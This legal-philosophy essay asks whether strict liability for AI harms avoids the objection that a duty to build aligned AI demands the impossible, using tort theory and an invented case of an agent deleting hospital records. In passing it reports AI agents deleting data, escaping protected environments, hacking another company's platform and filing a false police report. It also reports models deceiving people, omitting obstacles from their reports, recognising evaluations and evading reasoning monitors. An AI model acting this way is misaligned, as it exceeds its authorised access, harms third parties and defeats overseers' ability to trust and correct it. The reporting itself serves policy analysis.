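# Strict liability for AI harms as an alternative to a legal duty to build aligned AI

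## Duties, fault and liability

Strict liability for AI harms is a proposed rule under which the company that develops an AI system pays for the damage the system causes, however careful the company was. Courts already apply such a rule to people who use dynamite or keep wild animals. For AI, it is an alternative to directly requiring developers to release only aligned systems. An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and the law intend, including in situations they did not test. No developer can yet guarantee this, so critics object that a legal duty to build aligned AI would demand the impossible. Strict liability seems to avoid this objection because it lets developers release their systems and makes them pay if harm follows.

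In the United States, the argument is mostly about what the law should become. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence, or liability for carelessness, is the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Scholars who want stricter liability appear to outnumber those who defend negligence by a wide margin, though Ramakrishnan defends negligence.

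A company can take a precaution, such as running a test or installing a filter, and show a court the record. It can't do that with alignment, because alignment describes how a model behaves, including what it will do in future circumstances nobody has thought of. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) draws a similar contrast. An airbag that inflates in response to the physical triggers its maker specified has worked as intended, even if the passenger gets hurt. AI safety measures typically aim at outcomes, such as "do not crash", so any crash is a failure, whatever work went into preventing it.

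### What a claimant has to prove

Tort law covers most accidental injuries. A tort is an act or omission that harms people or property in a way for which the law gives a remedy. The victim, called the claimant (or "plaintiff" in American courts), sues the person who caused the harm, called the defendant. A claimant who wins usually receives compensatory damages, which are money to make up for the loss. A court may add punitive damages to punish egregious conduct, and sometimes it issues an injunction, an order to stop. Most American tort law is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains.

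To win in negligence, a claimant must ordinarily prove duty, breach, causation and harm. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, meaning a duty to take reasonable precautions, and breached it by taking fewer. The breach must have caused a harm that the law recognises, directly enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a phone meets all four requirements. If the driver was watching the road and the pedestrian left no time to brake, there is no breach and the driver is not liable.

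*Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) sets out the economists' test of reasonable precaution, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent (the size of the injury multiplied by its probability). If the expected loss is $100, leaving out a $90 precaution is negligent, but leaving out a $110 one is not. Many theorists dispute that reading of "reasonable". There is less dispute that the standard is impersonal. A defendant who was incapable of behaving as a reasonable person would is still negligent, even if they deserve no blame for that. A duty of care can therefore require more than a particular person can do, so the impossibility objection applies to some extent to negligence too.

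Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach. The claimant must prove that the defendant carried on an activity of the relevant kind and that the activity caused an injury. CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability*, a teaching text, summarizes these elements as action, causation and harm. The main American category is abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which carry serious risk even with due care.

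In *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, the legal philosopher Gardner (2001) argues that care counts neither for nor against the defendant under strict liability, which therefore differs from negligence with a very high standard of care. He describes the duty of care as an obligation to try, and the duty behind strict liability as an obligation to succeed. For example, a drunk driver who speeds past a pedestrian who happens not to step off the pavement has taken no care, but has injured nobody and so owes nothing. Someone who spends all day wrapping another person in cotton wool for safety, and sets off a previously unknown allergy, would have to pay damages under a strict rule.

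### The hospital's records

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, builds an AI agent that carries out computer tasks by itself. The developer runs every test known to the field, fixes the problems it finds, and releases the agent. A billing firm uses it to delete old files. The agent follows a live connection into a hospital's network and deletes the patient records and their backups. The hospital spends $40 million rebuilding the records.

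Accidents like the one in this invented case have happened. Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) that an agent did so in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware described a smaller loss in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, where the AI deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus.

For simplicity, the example assumes that the hospital can prove the agent caused the damage and that the court treats the records as damaged property. The second assumption matters because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue.

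Under a duty of care, the developer had to take reasonable precautions before release. If a jury finds that it did, the developer pays nothing, the hospital bears the $40 million loss, and the developer may keep offering the agent. The developer would still be wise to learn from the accident, because a precaution nobody had thought of last year may count as reasonable next year.

A developer that has run every test could still be found negligent. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil contends that negligence can't cover model misbehavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because no court can name the precaution that was missing. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless if a large residual risk remains after every reasonable precaution. Pennsylvania's highest court applied similar reasoning to medicines in 2014, when it held that a company breaches its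 duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On this account, a developer who told a jury that the danger was impossible to reduce would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this argument; each had pleaded that it took reasonable precautions. Negligence can therefore apply to a decision to release, but it is unclear whether a jury would condemn the release of a useful and heavily tested agent, since a drug that nobody should take is an extreme comparison.

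Next, suppose a statute imposes a strict conduct duty to release only aligned models. Such a duty requires a result, and a developer that fails to achieve it is in breach however hard it tried. The developer's tests were at best evidence of whether the agent was aligned, and the agent's behaviour has now shown that it was not. The developer has therefore broken the law and faces whatever penalty the statute sets, perhaps a fine. Some criminal offences already expose people to punishment for conduct that was not morally blameworthy. The fine goes to the state, so the hospital recovers its $40 million only if the statute or some other rule also gives it a claim. The developer may not keep the agent on the market, and may release a successor only if that one is aligned.

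The developer broke the law on the day it released the agent. It would have done so even if the agent had never interacted with a hospital, though perhaps nobody would have found out.

Under strict liability (assuming a court or legislature has extended it to AI agents), the developer is free to release the agent and has no separate duty to test it, although it has a financial reason to run any test that would save more in damages than it costs. Once the records are gone, the developer owes the hospital $40 million, and its testing is no defence. It may keep using the same agent, provided it also pays the next hospital that is harmed. Because the developer is liable only if the agent causes harm, it owes nothing for a misaligned agent that by luck never hurts anyone, whereas under the strict conduct duty releasing that agent is already an offence.

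A ban on release is the easiest of these laws to obey, since any company can refrain from releasing something. If the developer keeps the agent off the market, the billing firm never gets it, the hospital keeps its records, and there is nothing to pay, but everyone goes without whatever good the agent would have done. If the developer releases the agent anyway, it must stop releasing it and faces a penalty whether or not anything goes wrong. The ban doesn't cover the developer's internal use of its models, which can also cause harm. Ramakrishnan notes that one internally deployed model has already escaped from its developer and hacked into another company.

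The ban and the strict conduct duty are more similar than they appear, because a developer that can't verify alignment can be certain of complying with the duty only by releasing nothing.

### Liabilities that are easy to confuse with strict liability

Strict liability allows defences. If the hospital had carelessly left its backups open to any outside program, a court could reduce the award. Absolute liability, which is rare in tort law, allows none. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* gives workers' compensation as a near example. An employer pays a fixed scale of benefits for injuries at work, even if the injured employee was careless. In exchange, employees lose the right to bring an ordinary tort suit and get nothing for pain and suffering.

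Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong. An employer pays when an employee on company business drives into another car, however well the employer behaved, but only if the employee committed a tort, often negligence. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't commit a tort. Some scholars would have courts treat it as if it could, and hold the developer or user responsible. The court in the hospital case would then have to decide whether the software had been careless, and whom or what to compare it with. Ramakrishnan argues that a general-purpose agent has no natural comparison group of humans or machines.

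Products liability causes the most confusion, because American lawyers call it strict and much of it isn't. It makes commercial sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if the claimant can't prove that the seller was careless. But the claimant must prove a defect, and proving a design defect comes close to proving negligence. In 1997 the American Law Institute, whose "Restatements" summarise US law for judges, adopted a test that requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* calls this the most notable and controversial feature of the Institute's work on the subject. An older test asks whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have abolished or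 restricted that test in favour of weighing the design's risks against its benefits. A California jury doing that weighing considers how grave and how likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible and at what cost, which are much the same things a jury would consider in a negligence case.

A 1970 California appeal, reprinted by CALI, shows that strict liability can reach a defendant who did not design the product. A coin-operated washing machine restarted while an eleven-year-old boy was taking clothes out of it, and caught his arm. A switch costing about two dollars would have cut the power when the door opened, and some machines had included one since 1952. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury on strict liability, and the launderette's owner won. The appeal court reversed. The evidence of a defect was largely the missing switch, which a lawyer would also use to prove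 a designer careless, but strict liability applied to the owner, who had neither designed nor installed the machines.

It is unsettled whether AI models are products, although a federal trial court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a company's chatbots were. If they are, the hospital's claim could go either way. Under the alternative-design test, the hospital has to identify a safer way of building the agent, and there may be none if the developer had already tried everything known. The hospital would then lose, much as it would in negligence. But the Institute's current definition also counts a product's departure from its maker's intentions as a malfunction, for which the maker is liable even without fault. Geistfeld warns that a developer who builds in the goal "do not delete other people's files" would be liable every time the agent deleted some, however unavoidable the failure. Because that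 penalises developers for installing the safeguard, Geistfeld would have courts ask instead what consumers expect after an adequate warning of the danger.

The two most important rules for AI are the duty to release only aligned models and strict liability for the harm models do. If strict liability replaces the duty, the developer in the hospital case is no longer breaking the law and no longer has to withdraw its product. It owes $40 million but stays in business, which seems to answer the impossibility objection.

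Replacing a duty to release only aligned models with strict liability for harm may not remove the complaint that the law demands the impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who uses explosives as having a duty not to injure "full stop", which they fail to discharge whenever the blasting does damage, however careful they were. Gardner reads strict liability the same way. If this reading is right, strict liability still requires the developer to achieve a result, as well as to pay when it fails. Gardner also points out that being able to do something differs from being able to guarantee that one will. An AI agent might in fact turn out to be aligned, or never hurt anyone, so neither rule is strictly impossible to satisfy. But under either rule, the developer cannot make sure in advance that it will avoid a breach or liability, short of giving up the activity.

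## Ordering developers to achieve alignment

Suppose a statute forbids companies to release an AI model unless it is aligned. The impossibility objection, in its strongest form, is that even a careful developer would have no way to make sure it complied. Running every known test wouldn't be enough, because no test can establish how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried. If the model misbehaves a year later, the state punishes the developer for lacking a technique that the state's own experts also lack. And if every model now on sale is misaligned to some degree, every developer is already breaking the law, and officials can choose which of them to prosecute for reasons unrelated to safety.

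The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of what is wrong with such laws in *The Morality of Law*. Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight different ways. Some of Rex's rules are secret, some apply to acts people have already committed, and some command the impossible, such as one that makes it a crime to sneeze in the king's presence. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022), a set of teaching notes, reconstructs the main argument. Nobody can have a moral obligation to follow a rule they can't obey, and Fuller thought that a ruler whose commands create no such obligation has not produced a legal system at all, not even a bad one. The notes object that a state can have laws that nobody is morally obliged to obey, such as wicked ones. That seems right, and denying that the rule is really law would do little to help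 a developer facing a fine. But Fuller's complaint doesn't need so strong a conclusion, because an impossible rule can be a real law and still be defective.

Fuller also objected to impossible laws because of how they treat people. Governing by rules commits a ruler to seeing people as able to understand the rules, follow them and answer for their failures. In a passage reprinted in Catholic University's *Lon Fuller on “The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality”*, Fuller writes that ordering someone to do the impossible shows indifference to that person's "powers of self-determination". This objection matters less for a company than for a person, though a statute might also expose individual executives to punishment. Fuller's comparison with teaching applies better to companies. A teacher who sets a task beyond the class can still praise the pupils for what they managed, but officials enforcing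 an impossible law have to either punish people unjustly or overlook violations. If they overlook enough of them, people stop taking the law seriously.

Legislatures sometimes demand what an industry can't yet do. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut major exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, before they had the equipment to do it. The government postponed the deadlines, but catalytic converters eventually made cuts on that scale possible. A statute requiring alignment might push research forward in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because inspectors can measure exhaust, so a carmaker can tell whether it has complied.

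### Impossibility and lack of assurance

Fuller made the same complaint about strict liability, but Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, argues that he was mistaken, because strict liability is hardly ever impossible to avoid. A blaster whose explosion killed someone could have bought less dynamite. A landowner whose swimming pool flooded the house next door could have emptied the pool a week earlier. But neither could make sure of avoiding the harm at the time when it mattered. Gardner calls this problem lack of assurance, and he thinks it is a real failing in a law, because people should be able to foresee and avoid the legal consequences of what they do.

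Even Rex's rule against sneezing fits this description. Most courtiers will get through most audiences without sneezing, but none can be certain beforehand that they will.

This correction weakens the objection stated above. A duty to achieve alignment would be useless if alignment were impossible, but developers who merely lack assurance of achieving it can still improve their chances. A developer that tests thoroughly and withholds the models that fail is more likely to release an aligned one than a developer that tests nothing, so the statute gives developers a reason to test. But testing doesn't guarantee compliance, and a developer that complies will do so partly by luck.

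The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of criminal law gives a reason to care about assurance even if the statute makes developers more careful. Hart saw the law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what penalty an act carries and then decide whether to do it. On this view, if a legal system punishes only people who were at fault, people can predict when the state will punish them, their own choices help to determine whether it does, and those it punishes have at least had whatever they wanted from breaking the law. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart compares the excuses that criminal law allows, such as mistake and duress, with the rules that invalidate a will or a marriage on similar grounds, because both protect people's power to settle their own legal position by choosing.

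A developer under the alignment statute loses the first of these advantages almost entirely because it can't predict whether its model will be misaligned. It keeps part of the second because it chooses whether to release anything. The third is harder to judge. A company that releases a misaligned model by mistake did not choose to break the law, but it may still have earned a lot of money from the model.

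Hart acknowledged that criminal law contains some strict offences, but described them as mostly petty and usually punished by fines. He gave the example of selling adulterated milk, where a seller who took proper care and didn't know the milk was adulterated is still guilty. A duty to release only aligned models would have the same form, so there is precedent for it. But the penalties would probably have to be far larger to have any effect on a frontier developer, and Hart's argument gets stronger as penalties rise.

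The strength of the complaint about assurance also depends on whether a victim bears the loss when the defendant escapes liability. Gardner points out that in a suit for damages, someone has to bear the loss. If the court protects the defendant from an unforeseeable liability, the victim bears it. By contrast, if the state doesn't impose a criminal fine, the victim doesn't have to pay it instead. Defendants can also usually insure against damages, whereas courts have generally refused to enforce insurance against criminal penalties. Gardner concludes that private law can tolerate less assurance than criminal law can. In the hospital case, then, the developer's complaint about assurance has more force against a fine than against the hospital's claim for $40 million. It has the most force when the state fines a developer for a misaligned model that never hurt anyone.

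Some philosophers reply that leniency towards today's offender does have victims, because undeterred offenders will harm people later. Gardner answers that this burden is spread thinly over people nobody can identify in advance. That answer is plausible for ordinary crime but less convincing for frontier AI, where one release could harm millions of people at once. A legislature that feared such an accident could reasonably accept a rule that is unfair to some developers.

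Replacing the strict duty with a duty of care would not give developers complete assurance either. Gardner observes that negligence law largely requires people to behave reasonably, and that a criminal code written in such terms would seriously breach the rule of law. A developer under a duty of care knows it must take reasonable precautions but may not learn what those were until a jury decides.

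### Excessive precautions

The legal scholar Stephen Smith, in an essay to which Gardner was replying, objects to strict duties for a different reason, which is the conduct they encourage. The law of trespass forbids entering another person's land without permission, and an honest mistake about the boundary is no excuse. Someone determined never to break this rule would have to stay at home, perhaps neglecting more important duties. Lawmakers don't want anyone to behave like that, but their rule gives people a reason to. Smith argues that if lawmakers want people to take reasonable steps to avoid trespassing, they should make that the duty.

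For an AI developer, the equivalent of staying at home is releasing nothing. A developer might also remove so many of a model's abilities that it would be of little use to anyone.

Gardner replies that every duty invites overreaction. Negligence law requires only reasonable steps, yet schools ban nuts and parks ban ice-skating for fear of it. He also denies that a strict duty demands extreme precautions, because it requires a result and no particular amount of care. Smith thinks a duty to achieve a result must really be a duty to take certain steps, since otherwise people could not use it to plan their actions. Gardner answers that this assumes the point at issue. If lawyers may interpret every law so that it gives good guidance, no law can ever fail to give it.

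Gardner argues in an earlier essay that beyond some point extra care stops working. A person crossing hot coals does worse by choosing each step carefully. A tightrope walker needs to take great care, but one who practises all afternoon may fall from tiredness in the evening. A duty to achieve a result gives nobody a reason to take care that makes the result less likely. This may apply to safety training, where a developer that keeps retraining a model until it passes a test could end up with one that has learned to recognise the test.

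Gardner seems right about what a strict duty means, but that doesn't settle how a nervous company would react to one. Whether the reaction would be excessive depends on what the legislature wanted. A duty to release only aligned models would frighten some companies into withholding useful ones, which would be excessive if the legislature wanted those models released after reasonable testing. If it instead wanted no releases until somebody solves alignment, a developer that releases nothing has understood the duty correctly, though a ban would have been a clearer way to write the law.

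### Building an aligned model, being sure of it and proving it

People who call alignment impossible may mean that no one can build an aligned model, that no one can be sure of having built one, or that no one can prove it to a regulator. These claims have different legal consequences. If no one can build an aligned model, a duty to release only aligned ones amounts to a ban on releasing models. If developers might build one but can't be sure they have, each release risks breaching the duty, and the risk depends partly on how carefully the developer works.

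If the only difficulty is proving alignment to a regulator, the effect of a legal duty to build aligned AI depends on who has the burden of proof. If the state must prove that a model is misaligned, a developer can release the model and face no penalty until there is evidence against it. A developer that must instead prove alignment before release has to keep even a perfectly aligned model off the market until it can do so.

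On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A developer can therefore sometimes be sure that a model is not aligned and withhold it, but this doesn't help with models that pass the tests.

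OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored about the same as an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes a less favorable finding from the system card, the document on testing and safety that developers publish with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

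Suppose a regulator will count a model as aligned if it fails in fewer than one task in a million. A model that fails in a fraction p of tasks has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests in a row. If it fails in exactly one task in a million, this chance drops to 5 percent only after about three million tests, so a developer would need roughly that many tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident of meeting the standard. That is a lot of testing, though perhaps feasible for software. (An agent that only narrowly met the standard and carried out 100 million tasks a day would still fail about 100 times a day.) But the calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. If a model can tell when it is being tested, three million passes may show only how it behaves in tests.

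In October 2026, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

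Failures have also occurred outside the laboratory. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by four nonprofits against five AI companies, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments in July 2026, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The complaint lists further incidents involving AI agents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It alleges that the companies know there is no reliable method of controlling their systems. These are one side's allegations and no court has tested them yet, but METR, which had no stake in the lawsuit, has similar doubts.

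Together, these sources strongly support the claim that no developer can currently be sure its model is aligned, which means that no developer can honestly prove it to a regulator. METR's experience suggests that a regulator might be even worse at judging this than the developer, since the public evidence had made Anthropic's monitoring look better than METR later judged it to be.

The claim that no one *can* build an aligned model is much less certain. Failures in existing models don't show that a better one is out of reach, and some model may already be aligned without anyone being able to confirm it. The answer also depends on how strict a standard "reliably" sets in the definition of alignment. Probably no widely used model is aligned if one serious lapse is disqualifying, but some might already be if a legislature would accept a low rate of minor lapses. A statute that left "reliably"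 undefined would add vagueness, also on Fuller's list, to the problem of assurance.

### What existing and proposed laws command

American laws written specifically for frontier developers mostly require disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state statutes: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois. All three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and reduce serious risks from its models. The Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

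Developers can be far more certain of complying with rules of this kind, because a company knows whether it has published a document. Incident reporting is a little less certain, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took days to notice the July escape. The Institute adds that these laws hold developers to their own safety commitments. A developer that promised an aligned model might therefore put itself under a strict duty, but it can avoid this by promising procedures instead.

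Other proposals would ban some AI systems outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI, Reason reported in November. It has not become law. A developer could be sure of complying by stopping work, but one that continued with smaller projects would be less sure, because a model might develop a listed trait that nobody planned.

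In their lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, the nonprofits ask a court for much the same result without new legislation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices, accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and want an order barring further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs also answer the impossibility objection, arguing in their complaint that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable. On this view, a company that can't make a product safe has a reason to stop making it and no grounds for complaining about the law.

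That answer is persuasive up to a point. Nobody is forced to build frontier models, so a developer can't claim that the law has trapped it. But the answer supports an order to stop building them better than an order to achieve alignment. If the plaintiffs' real position is that nobody should build these systems until someone can control them, a court can order that directly, and every company will know how to comply. The argument about unsafe products doesn't settle whether stopping would be worth what everyone else would lose.

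Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI could comply with such an order by submitting to the oversight, even if the overseers approved a model that turned out to be misaligned.

Eight other states have sought the closest thing to an order to achieve alignment. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits seek financial penalties and, according to Claims Journal, an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that only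 some of the states requested this order, and that OpenAI would have to be able to demonstrate alignment rather than ensure it.

The difference in wording could matter a good deal. If the order let OpenAI proceed with *aligned* models, OpenAI could still take the chance that a model it developed would turn out to be aligned. If it had to *ensure* alignment, it would need to be sure before it started, and if it had to *demonstrate* alignment, it would need to convince a court or someone the court appointed. Since no developer can currently be sure of alignment, either reported version would in effect ban self-improving models for now, but the ban would lift if the science improved. The states might be content with that. Such an order would also be easier to obey than the statute imagined at the start of this section, since OpenAI would know before developing a model that it had not met the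 condition.

None of these measures is yet a law in force that requires developers to achieve alignment. The three state statutes don't require it, the federal bill, which would impose a prohibition, has not been enacted, and the eight states are asking courts for an order that would apply only to OpenAI. Their suits rest mostly on existing law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the primary charge as making unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, particularly to children. The suits also cover agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa's has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But so far as the charge is false advertising, OpenAI could avoid repeating the offence by no longer describing ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, even if the product did not improve.

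## Liability as a charge on a permitted activity

Fuller objected to strict liability in general, but he saw a way to defend the rule that makes a blasting company pay for damage however careful it was. In a passage that Gardner quotes, Fuller describes the rule as a kind of tax on blasting. The company may blast, provided it pays for any damage that results. He thought lawmakers could keep such a rule but needed to define clearly which activities carry this "special surcharge of legal responsibility".

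The same reasoning seems to free a liability rule for AI from the impossibility objection, which applies to commands. On Fuller's reading, strict liability lets a developer release whatever model it has, on condition that it pays for the damage. It doesn't command the developer to release a harmless model. To stay within the law, the developer has to recognise that it is carrying on the charged activity and pay when a court tells it to. A solvent developer can be sure of doing both, even though it can't be sure that its agent will never delete a hospital's records.

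The comparison with a tax is loose. A shopkeeper knows the rate of sales tax, but a blaster may owe nothing one year and millions the next. Insurance can make the blaster's costs more predictable. If a blaster has a 1 in 100 chance each year of doing $5 million of damage, the average cost is $50,000 a year, and an insurer might take on the risk for somewhat more than that. Insurers would find it harder to set a premium for AI agents, which have a short accident record. Damages also differ from taxes in that they go to the victim rather than the state.

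Still, the comparison holds on the point Fuller's argument depends on. An importer who reasonably but wrongly believes that a shipment is exempt from import tax still owes the tax, and nobody thinks the importer did wrong by importing. Gardner adds that a reasonable mistake may excuse the importer from a separate penalty for failing to report the shipment. So the law can already attach a strict charge and a fault-based penalty to the same activity.

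### The steamship at Duluth

Courts sometimes order people to pay for damage they did while acting properly. The best-known American example is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1910. The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth on 27 November 1905 when a storm began. By about ten that night, when the crew finished unloading, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and was still rising. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come, so they kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each rope that wore or broke, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves lifted the ship and threw it against the dock, causing damage that a jury put at $500.

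The judges found that the crew had shown good judgment, and that leaving the dock would have been highly imprudent. They still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. They compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it once he can. They added that if the crew had borrowed a valuable cable lying on the dock, nobody would doubt that the shipowner had to pay for it.

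The opinion also discusses a Vermont case in which a vessel tied up at a private dock in a storm without permission. The dock owner's employee untied it, it drifted ashore, and the Vermont court held the dock owner liable. The Minnesota judges believed that if the vessel had stayed and damaged the dock, its owner would have had to pay for the damage. Under the two cases, a vessel in danger may stay at the dock and the dock owner may not untie it, but the vessel's owner pays for any damage it does to the dock. A developer would be in a very similar position under Fuller's reading.

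But *Vincent* gives less support for charging people for accidents. The judges said the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the *Reynolds* in the harbour and thrown it against the dock, or if its ropes had broken without anyone's negligence and it had hit another boat. An AI agent unexpectedly deleting a hospital's records looks more like the ropes breaking than like the crew choosing to keep the ship tied to the dock. Two judges dissented even on the actual facts, calling the damage an inevitable accident. They thought that someone who builds a dock and agrees to let ships moor there takes the risk of storms.

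*Vincent* is therefore good evidence that a duty to pay needn't imply misconduct, but it only weakly supports charging careful developers for accidents. A defender of the charge must add that the developer knowingly chose to expose hospitals to a risk for its own profit, though it didn't choose to damage this hospital.

### Prices, sanctions and the right to refuse

Lawyers usually follow *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter 1984) in distinguishing a price, which is money someone must pay for doing what the law permits, from a sanction, which is a burden officials impose for doing what the law forbids. Cooter recommends prices when officials can measure the harm but don't know how people ought to behave, and sanctions when the reverse is true. AI seems well suited to a price in one respect, since nobody knows which precautions would produce an aligned model.

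Cooter (1999) explains in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* that a price and a sanction also call for different amounts of money. The right price equals the victim's loss, while a sanction has to exceed the offender's gain to deter a rational offender. Suppose the agent that wiped the hospital's records earns its developer $200 million. Under a price, the developer pays the hospital $40 million and keeps $160 million, which is how the rule is meant to work. A $40 million fine would fail as a sanction because the developer would release the agent again. Deterring the release would take a fine of more than $200 million.

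Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, start from the victim's side and describe three ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to, such as a house or clean air. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it needs the holder's agreement. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it without agreement if they pay a value that a court or other public body sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it, even to a willing buyer. The same house can come under different rules. A neighbour who wants it has to make an acceptable offer, but a government that needs the land can take it and pay compensation.

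Strict liability would protect the hospital's records with a liability rule, under which the developer could put them at risk but would have to pay if the agent destroyed them. A property rule would require the developer to get consent from the hospital, and from everyone else the agent might harm, before releasing it. A statute that allows only aligned models to be released goes further and resembles an inalienability rule, because releasing a misaligned agent would be unlawful even if the hospital agreed to accept it for a fee.

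Calabresi and Melamed give two reasons why the law doesn't simply charge a robber the value of what he took. The first is that a court's valuation is only an approximation, so a robber's willingness to pay it doesn't show that he values the thing more than its owner does. The second is that he knew what he wanted and whose it was, so he could have offered to buy it. The criminal law therefore adds an extra amount, which they call a "kicker", to stop people from taking other people's property at a fixed price. A driver, by contrast, doesn't know before an accident whom to negotiate with.

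A developer releasing an agent is mostly in the same position as a driver, who can't negotiate with accident victims beforehand because he doesn't know who they will be. That can change after an accident. Suppose the developer learns that the agent will wipe the records of any hospital that uses a particular backup system, and that thirty hospitals use it. The developer could then call those hospitals. Calabresi and Melamed see no efficiency reason to let people knowingly inflict damage and pay afterwards when they could have negotiated first, and they think injunctions or criminal penalties are appropriate in such cases. Their argument therefore supports a charge for accidents whose victims the developer couldn't identify beforehand, but not a general right to keep destroying hospital records for $40 million each time.

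### Staying out of the business

Gardner agrees with Fuller that a charge of this kind can largely meet the demand for assurance. He observes that in most legal systems, strict liability in private law covers only harm done in the course of some particular activity, and that people generally know when they are engaged in that activity and could have avoided it. They can therefore make sure in advance that they won't be strictly liable. Someone can avoid strict liability for explosions by not blasting, or for floods by not bringing water onto their land, and a business can avoid strict liability for breach of contract by promising only its best endeavours.

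Gardner thinks that letting companies avoid strict liability by staying out of an activity has an advantage over a fault requirement, which gives defendants some protection at the expense of the people they injure. A company that stays out of blasting is safe from lawsuits over blasting, and its neighbours lose nothing because it exposes them to no blasting risk.

A developer that releases no AI models can be sure of avoiding liability, but it can be just as sure of not violating a statute that forbids releasing misaligned models. If "you could have stayed out" is a good answer to a developer who objects to liability, it is also a good answer to one who objects to the statute. If it is a poor answer to the second developer, because a whole industry would have to shut down to be safe from prosecution, it can't be much better for the first. The option of staying out therefore can't be what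 makes liability easier to defend than the statute.

The two rules still differ for a developer that wants to release a model. Under the statutory duty to build aligned AI, the developer can be sure of staying within the law, and of having nothing to pay, only if it releases nothing. Under liability, read as a charge, it still cannot release a model and be sure of having nothing to pay, but it can be sure of staying within the law if it pays for whatever goes wrong.

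In the hospital case, the careful developer has broken the law under the statute, but under strict liability it only has to pay for the harm. The difference matters to its directors even before the accident, because American company law lets a board take lawful risks for profit but doesn't let it knowingly break the law because the fine looks affordable. Under liability, the directors can treat the release as an ordinary business decision.

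Someone might reply that this is only a difference in words. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. If the legislature set the fine at exactly the victim's loss, paid the money to the victim, and attached no other consequence, the bad man wouldn't care which of the two laws he was under.

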